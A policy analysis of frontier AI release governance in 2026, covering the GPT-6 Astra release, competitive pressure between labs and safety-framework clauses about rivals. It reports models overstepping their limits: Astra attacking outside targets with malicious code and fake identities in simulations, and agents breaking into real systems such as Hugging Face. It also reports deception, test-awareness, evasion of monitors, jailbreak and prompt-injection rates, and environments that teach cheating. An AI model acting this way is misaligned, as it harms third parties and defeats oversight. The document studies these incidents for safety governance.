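At Anthropic, experts draft a risk report, which colleagues then criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. The officer is an employee responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework, which includes checking major contracts against it and receiving reports of violations. The chief executive and the officer then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit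 Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Approval from the board and the trust is needed only if the decision depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create.

Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. At least 200 employees see each final report without redactions, so many people would know if an executive ignored a serious warning.

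Anthropic's outside review comes after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. The company requires it if a report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

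### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

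On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. By then the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was revising its rules for Critical models about two weeks before it released a Critical model.

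The most worrying outside result came from the AI Security Institute. Models had recently attacked real open-source projects, whose code many other programs rely on, so the institute simulated that situation. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code, invented identities, and made honest contributions to a project to win its developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

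Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act outside a test. The institute did not know whether this was the reason and began further experiments. It also noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had misbehaved after wrongly claiming that parts of a real environment were simulated. On September 29, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported a much higher rate than the 12% in the system card. Changing one instruction had already moved the rate from 12% to 0.4%, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often Astra would run such attacks when working for customers.

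The institute's other results were better. It found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, after concluding that it met the Critical threshold. It had trained the model to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past refusals, and to refuse more requests from users it had flagged as high-risk. It also extended its monitoring to all customer use in which the model operates tools. At launch, customers could use Astra for defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to give advanced cyber access first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

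Monitoring, one of OpenAI's safeguards, had become weaker. The monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In tests that pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI was still confident enough to release Astra because the model had respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. That justification depends on behaviour tests, and Astra often recognised when it was being tested. On September 9, six days after release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of this limitation.

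Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether such safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the decision without needing the agreement of any outside evaluator.

### Why the evidence now concerns safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI could still argue that its models were safe to release because they weren't capable enough to cause severe harm, even without safeguards. It can't make that argument about Astra's cyber capabilities, so the case for release has to be that malicious users won't be able to use them and that the model won't misuse them on its own.

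In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable's safeguards block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks that the underlying model can do.

OpenAI's framework lists three claims a company might make about malicious users: the model refuses to give them dangerous help, monitoring catches them before they do too much harm, and the company gives access only to people it trusts. Each claim needs its own evidence. For instance, a test of refusals doesn't measure how quickly staff would notice an attacker who got through.

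Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting past a model's safeguards. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of working, 1,000 attacks would have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra with attacks chosen from its own competitions. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this big improvement, determined attackers can still succeed, so OpenAI also has to detect them between attempts and cut off their access.

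Safeguards also need upkeep after release, because somebody can discover a new jailbreak the next day, or steal the weights and run the model without monitoring. OpenAI says it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A company that does this well knows in advance which events should make it reconsider a release.

### Releases that tests have changed

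Few outside evaluations are documented to have changed or delayed a release. Probably the clearest case is from 2025, when Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 was unusually willing to deceive and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic trained the model further, released a later version, and disclosed the advice in the model's system card. The advice is not known to have delayed the launch.

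With Astra, OpenAI paused work because of internal tests and expert advice, before it announced any outside testing. The institute's findings about attacks on open-source projects did not stop the release. Outside testers had a smaller effect by joining internal testers in a programme to find jailbreaks, and OpenAI fixed weaknesses before launch. Two months later, it adjusted how readily the GPT-6.2 models refused high-risk requests after finding that they had become worse at resisting jailbreaks.

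The most dramatic case, the withdrawal of Fable 5 under US export controls, happened after the model's release. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model had been public for three days when someone told Anthropic about a jailbreak. The problem was a flaw in the safeguards, and the government did not act through its testing agreements.

So few cases are hard to interpret. Evaluators may rarely find anything serious enough to justify a delay, or companies may fix problems before anyone writes about them. Some tests are too short or too late to matter. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them.

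## What companies have done when a rival pulled ahead

Apollo's three days with Astra raise the question of whether developers rush safety tests to keep up with rivals. Since 2022, several companies have changed their plans after a rival's advance, and in 2026 OpenAI slowed down while its competitors were close behind. Nearly all the evidence comes from the press and the companies.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

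When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had powerful language models but had not released a general chatbot to the public. Google declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten its search business (Goldman, 2025). Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public the next month.

In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that the leader of Google's AI ethics reviewers had overruled members of her team who thought Bard could cause harm and was not ready. Employees had complained that Bard gave dangerous advice about scuba diving and landing a plane. Google replied that the reviewers had raised concerns, but that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch with added safeguards.

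Of these cases, this one has the clearest report of a company overriding a safety objection while trying to catch up. But the objection concerned harmful advice, and no developer had yet published a safety framework, so the episode is weak evidence about dangerous-capability testing.

### DeepSeek R1 and the reports of shorter tests

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that reasons step by step, and published its weights. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, at a much lower price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini on January 31, but it had said in December that it planned to launch the model around the end of January. Altman evidently wanted to move faster, but the o3-mini date doesn't show that OpenAI did, and nothing in the episode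 shows whether testing suffered.

That April, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing and reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. Some testers would get less than a week with o3. Testers had been given six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper linked the change to OpenAI's wish to keep its competitive edge.

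OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation probably explains part of the reduction, since a computer can get through a question set much faster than people. But it can't shorten a laboratory uplift trial or give an expert time to follow up a surprising answer. GPT-4 is also an unusual comparison, because OpenAI took those six months partly to avoid setting off a race.

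### OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it went to the top of industry leaderboards. ChatGPT's traffic was already slowing, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*. On December 1, Altman declared a code red and told staff that OpenAI would delay work on advertising, AI agents and other projects to focus on improving ChatGPT.

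Sun (2025) cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI had also moved the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to December 9. The model came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that selected customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before Altman's memo. OpenAI could have finished the model in November and then brought its launch forward, so both accounts can be true.

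Losing even a week or two can matter, since the AI Security Institute needs about that long for quick automated tests. But if OpenAI ran its safety tests while customers were trying the model, the earlier launch may not have cut testing at all. Some employees reportedly wanted a delay, but according to IBTimes UK they wanted it to develop the model further, not for safety. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. The improvements she listed concerned self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, which have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

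Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that Gemini 3 had done less damage to ChatGPT than Altman had feared, and that he expected to end the code red in January. If OpenAI had skipped tests in early December, it would have taken that risk in response to a threat that shrank within weeks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's staff had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that one flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. An outside evaluation, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up over earlier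 frontier models, in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic held Claude Mythos back mainly to give the software industry time to prepare. Once a model can find flaws quickly, the slow part is checking them, telling the people responsible and getting fixes installed. If a model needs an hour to find a flaw that takes a month to fix, a public release lets attackers use the flaw for most of that month. Giving defenders the model first lets them start fixing flaws before attackers start looking for them.

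The other reason was a lack of safeguards. A request to find flaws in a program can look the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or an attacker, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers would also block many defenders. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for general release.

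At first, about 50 organisations received the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, so at least one rival developer could try the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though that figure does not show how many had been fixed.

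OpenAI caught up with the April version of Mythos Preview in about a month. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones, the institute's simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts, which matched Mythos Preview's first result. Anthropic was probably still ahead, because its newer Mythos checkpoint had also completed the institute's second range. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) likewise described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs. Anthropic expected many other companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months of June, and warned that they might release their models without safeguards against misuse.

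The two companies restricted access in different ways:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | About 50 partner organisations |
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | Verified defenders, in a programme growing to thousands |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | About 150 more organisations |
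| June 9 | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | The public |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Existing Mythos Preview users |
| September 3 | Full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | A small group of testers |

The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* calls GPT-5.4-Cyber a direct response to Project Glasswing. The timing supports this, but OpenAI had started its trusted-access programme in February, as Willison (2026) points out. Users verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, and the models then refuse them less often. OpenAI therefore limited access to versions with weaker safeguards, whereas Anthropic had kept every version of Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI's approach helps more defenders but relies on the ordinary version's safeguards to stop attackers.

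Anthropic took a similar approach on June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview and one week after writing that good enough safeguards did not exist. It released Fable 5, which passes risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can't complete the most dangerous requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that staff and outside testers had tried to get past these protections before launch. Three days after the release, the US government imposed its export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic may have released Fable 5 quickly because of pressure from GPT-5.5, or because, as it says, it had finished safeguards it considered strong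 enough.

By September both companies were releasing a protected model to the public and reserving its full cyber abilities for vetted users. This was partly imitation, but the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners. Meta, by contrast, released Muse Glimmer in August, a model with downloadable weights that runs on a laptop, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "superintelligence for everyone", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). A model that small is unlikely to match Mythos Preview at hacking, but if Meta publishes the weights of a much stronger model, it will not be able to restrict the dangerous abilities to people it trusts.

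None of these reports describes a company cutting safety tests in response to Mythos Preview. The clearest sign of strain comes from Anthropic, the company in the lead, which admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could check them. These environments are simulated tasks that a model practises on in large numbers, and a badly built one can teach the model to cheat. In April, the month it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic doesn't blame competition for the problems.

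### OpenAI's pause in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other parts of the pause lasted longer than the two weeks usually given in press reports. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Astra's release slipped by what a spokesperson called "a certain number of weeks".

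OpenAI used the two weeks to isolate its test environments and expand its monitoring. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring is ongoing, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers.

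Anthropic did not slow down in response, at least publicly. On August 14 it said it had no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31 it disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks because its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. Anthropic had looked for such incidents because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure probably did more to slow Anthropic than OpenAI's pause did. Anthropic also suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, so for a time this precaution reduced testing. Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, pressed ahead.

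Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter arguing that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can do so for a few weeks, though a six-month pause would be a much harder test. OpenAI lost little ground because Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, came out only two days before Astra.

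Competition for staff may even have given OpenAI a reason to pause. Several of its safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not slowed down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

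Delaying a release doesn't always give outside evaluators more time. OpenAI held Astra back for weeks, but Apollo still had only three days to test it. OpenAI's own testing capacity was also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each area of risk now reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). The reply did not include the number of people who do the testing.

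### Faster products and weaker tests

There is good evidence that a rival's advance changes what a company works on. Google and OpenAI both moved staff and projects within weeks. There is less evidence that it weakens safety testing, and most of it comes from unnamed sources in the Bloomberg and Financial Times reports. Those reports still deserve weight, because neither company denied the basic facts. Google acknowledged that reviewers had identified risks, and OpenAI acknowledged that testing took less time.

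It can be hard to tell why a company missed a test. Haste could explain why Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the UK institute's tests, but the White House's request that American agencies test first may explain it equally well. To tell which, outsiders would need to compare the company's testing schedule from before the rival's announcement with the one it followed. Companies rarely publish either schedule, so the lack of reports about skipped tests in the other cases is only weak evidence that none were skipped.

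The cases also differ in what the rival had achieved. ChatGPT, R1 and Gemini 3 mainly threatened other companies' business. Only with Mythos Preview was the advance itself a dangerous capability, and the nearest competitor, OpenAI, also restricted access to its most permissive models. That is encouraging, but it is one example. OpenAI already had an access programme, needed only about a month to catch up, and was dealing with a government that wanted restrictions. A company that is a year behind, or that publishes its weights, might respond differently.

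## What companies' written policies say about a rival's advance

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest cyber models in 2026 largely at their own discretion, with some pressure from the US government. A written policy could instead commit a company in advance to a particular response when a rival pulls ahead. Several safety frameworks mention competitors, but the clauses about them mostly depend on how well the rival protects its models, and almost none take effect because of a capability leap alone.

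### How Anthropic's policy came to depend on its rivals

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, described one extreme case in which the company might loosen its own restrictions after consulting governments. In that case, a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, would be developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

The version of Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025 had a broader exception. In the main text, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little to the danger in that case. The company would still have to acknowledge the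 overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, divided its safety measures into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic no longer promises to take those measures if other developers don't.

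For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to its recommendations for the industry, and it expects to keep meeting those recommendations. The two differ most for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models protect the weights at roughly Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by the world's best state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and publish what it finds. These measures might not bring it up to Level 4.

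Williams and Freund thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. But they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Since version 3.0, the policy has also included Appendix A, a set of commitments that depend on competitors. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development in any circumstances, including ones the policy does not mention. The newest version is 3.4, from July 8, 2026.

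### The three cases in Appendix A

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one | Clear evidence about competitors | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
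| Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence about all of them | To match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about that measure | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

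A model is "highly capable" only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The two commitments to delay therefore do not cover advances in hacking or biology alone. If a rival announced a model far better than any other at breaking into computer networks, but the model did not cross that threshold, Appendix A would not require Anthropic to delay anything.

In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that that threshold is not met if AI speeds up research enormously but something else, such as a shortage of chips, holds the overall rate of progress steady. It excluded this case because a steady rate gives less reason to expect further acceleration. A rival could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research without having a highly capable model in Anthropic's sense.

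On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had determined it met its own threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that this model probably does not meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. Mowshowitz disagrees with the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, partly because METR had just estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

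The filing may satisfy half of the condition for the case in which Anthropic leads, since the appendix includes models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be hard to find. In spring 2026, OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's first result on a simulated network in only about a month.

A rival's leap can end Anthropic's commitment to delay, even if Anthropic was ahead. Suppose Anthropic is clearly ahead in March and holds back a highly capable model to finish its safeguards. In April a rival announces a model that is just as good. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so it is no longer committed to waiting until its safeguards are ready. If that rival and any others with such models can all show that they have contained the danger, Anthropic must still do the same before it goes on. If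 the rival refuses to explain its safeguards, Anthropic has no remaining commitment to delay.

### A rival ahead with weak or unknown safeguards

None of the three cases covers a rival that is ahead and careless. Anthropic would not be in the lead, so it would have no duty to wait as the leader. It would also have no duty to match the industry's protection, because that duty applies only if *all* competitors with highly capable models can make a strong safety argument. If OpenAI and Google could each make one but a third such competitor could not, Anthropic would not have to match even OpenAI and Google.

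Anthropic's promise to delay under Appendix A binds it only if it has strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards, so a rival whose safeguards are unknown also releases it from the promise. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies and will then have to use its best judgement. The less competitors reveal about their safety measures, the fewer delays Appendix A can require.

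A careless rival might still have one excellent safety measure, such as a filter that catches more jailbreaks. Anthropic would then have to make a significant effort to match that measure, if it could do so at similar cost, but could keep developing and releasing models in the meantime.

Anthropic has written that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases that Appendix A does not cover. That leaves the decision to the company's leaders when they are behind and under the most pressure to catch up.

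### When Anthropic relies on other companies' risks

If a careless rival is ahead, Anthropic can argue that its own model adds little to the existing danger. It must follow extra rules if it uses this argument, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. The rules apply when Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and its reasons for going ahead depend partly on marginal risk. Its risk report must then cover four more subjects:

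- what Anthropic knows about how its models and safeguards, current and future, compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- any benefits of keeping its existing models available or of advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The risk report normally goes to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after executives have approved it. If the analysis plays a "major role" in the decision, both bodies must explicitly approve the report.

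Suppose a rival has published the weights of a model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon, and Anthropic wants to release a model with similar abilities and looser filters because determined users can already get the information elsewhere. Anthropic would have to admit that the absolute risk is high, describe the rival's model and safeguards, and persuade both bodies. This puts the decision before people who do not run the company day to day, but it doesn't limit how much risk they may accept.

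The procedure may also be slow for an emergency, because risk reports are months apart. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, but the policy's approval rule doesn't cover that analysis. Anthropic could still ask the two bodies to approve such a release beforehand, and a stricter rule would require it to.

Outsiders would have only a limited view of the comparison with competitors, because Anthropic can redact trade secrets and other sensitive material from the public report, though it must disclose that each redaction exists. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of any part of a risk report. Its members could therefore have someone check Anthropic's claims about its rivals before they approve anything, but the policy does not require them to.

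### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses the careless rival directly. The clause applies when another developer has a system with High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and lacks safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area, on four conditions:

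1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's summary of its framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, while the framework itself covers one that develops or releases it. Under the framework's wording, a model that a rival uses only internally could count, but OpenAI would have great difficulty rigorously confirming how another company protects a model that nobody outside that company has used.

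A capability leap alone does not trigger the clause. If Google released a model far ahead of anything OpenAI had, with safeguards as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI would have no grounds to change its requirements. But a company a year behind OpenAI could trigger the clause by publishing the weights of a model that reaches High in biology and has no working protections.

In that example the fourth condition would be easy to meet, since almost any refusal is more protective than none. The main constraint would be that OpenAI would have to judge that looser safeguards add little to the overall risk. It could loosen only its biology safeguards. The clause does not allow it to shorten its tests or raise its capability thresholds.

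When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides in its ordinary reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's own look sufficient without anyone using the adjustment clause, and then the duty to announce a change would not arise.

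OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 serves as its published framework under California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless the company adds measures that reduce the risk enough. Its rules for accepting risk include no exception for a careless rival. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards under the adjustment clause, it would still have to satisfy these rules, and regulators could hold it to them. But the protection is only partial, because OpenAI also decides what level of risk is acceptable.

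The adjustment clause dates from the April 2025 version of the framework, which appears to be the latest published. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

### OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a rival

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

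Of the commitments discussed here, OpenAI's promise to assist a rival project comes closest to a response to a rival's leap, because it applies when the rival is ahead and requires OpenAI to do something drastic. The promise covers only projects that share OpenAI's values and take safety seriously, so it does not help with a careless rival.

The Charter does not name anyone to decide whether a competitor is "value-aligned" or how close it is to AGI, and it sets no procedure for the decision. OpenAI could conclude that the rival was too careless, or that OpenAI was just as close to AGI.

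It is unclear whether the promise still binds OpenAI, so a competitor would be unwise to count on the company's help. OpenAI is not known to have acted on the promise. The Preparedness Framework has no procedure for carrying it out, and the adjustment clause is based on the assumption that OpenAI will keep competing. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the same assumption in a post from around the start of December 2026. They wrote that they want "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They also proposed common safety standards, so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. A company could support all of this and still stand aside for a rival close to AGI, but the plan in the post is different from the one in the Charter.

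### Other companies and the EU Code

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Some safety measures lose much of their value to society unless every relevant developer adopts them, so the company presented these measures as recommendations for the whole industry. For example, securing Google's model weights does little to protect the public if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from another developer.

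The reservation gives Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, because it does not require the company to confirm anything about a rival, announce a change or stay more protective than anyone else. Version 3.1, from April 17, 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some domains, according to an update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025). These levels concern models' abilities, not competitors' behaviour.

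Amazon, Microsoft and Meta take rivals into account less directly, in how they measure danger. Amazon's 2025 framework sets its threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what is already available, including models with downloadable weights. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

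Under these definitions, a rival's release can change the result of a test. Suppose novices succeed at a harmless laboratory task 10% of the time with a search engine, 30% with a rival's downloadable model and 35% with Amazon's new one. Amazon's model raises the success rate by 25 percentage points compared with the search engine, but by only 5 compared with the rival's model. If Amazon counts the rival's model as a publicly available tool, its own model might stay below the threshold and need no extra safeguards, without Amazon having to invoke any exception. OpenAI avoids this problem in its High threshold for biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

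xAI's 2025 framework has no similar clause about competitors. It does allow the company to weigh benefits against risks. For example, xAI might release a model with dangerous cyber abilities if the model would help defenders more than attackers. A rival's leap could affect that balance in either direction, and xAI would decide which.

The EU Code of Practice is stricter than any of these. A signatory must show that its own model's risks are acceptable before proceeding, and the Code has no general exception for a developer whose competitor accepts more risk. Signatories are still expected to monitor competitors, because their risk assessments can include market analyses of other models' capabilities. OpenAI lists such analyses, and lessons from other deployed models, among its own sources. A rival's leap should therefore at least lead a signatory to update its assessment.

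The Code allows lighter testing for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. A developer can't qualify by comparing its model with a careless rival's, because the comparison model's own risks must be acceptable. The developer must also know enough about the comparison model's design, abilities and safeguards to judge how safe it is.

### The policies side by side

| Policy | Rival's safeguards strong | Rival's safeguards weak | Rival's safeguards unknown | Does it matter whether the rival is ahead or level? |
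|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Requires equal or better protection, with delays if needed, if all rivals with highly capable models qualify | Requires no delay; permits a marginal-risk argument, with extra approval if it plays a major role | Requires no delay; leaves the response to Anthropic's judgement | No, but a clear lead by Anthropic creates a duty to delay |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Requires its usual safeguards | Permits looser safeguards in the same area, on four conditions | Requires its usual safeguards, because it cannot confirm the trigger | No |
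| OpenAI, 2018 Charter | Requires OpenAI to stop competing and assist, if the rival is close to AGI and shares its values | Leaves open | Leaves open | Yes, the rival must be about to get there first |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Offers less reason to hold back from shared measures | Permits it not to adopt measures that others have not adopted | Leaves open | No |
| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | Require their usual safeguards at their own thresholds | May judge their own models less dangerous by comparison | Leave open | No, what counts is what people can already use |
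| xAI, 2025 | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Requires acceptable risk | Requires acceptable risk | Requires acceptable risk | No |

The duties in the "strong" column of Anthropic's row concern only highly capable models, but Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safety measure could apply in any column.

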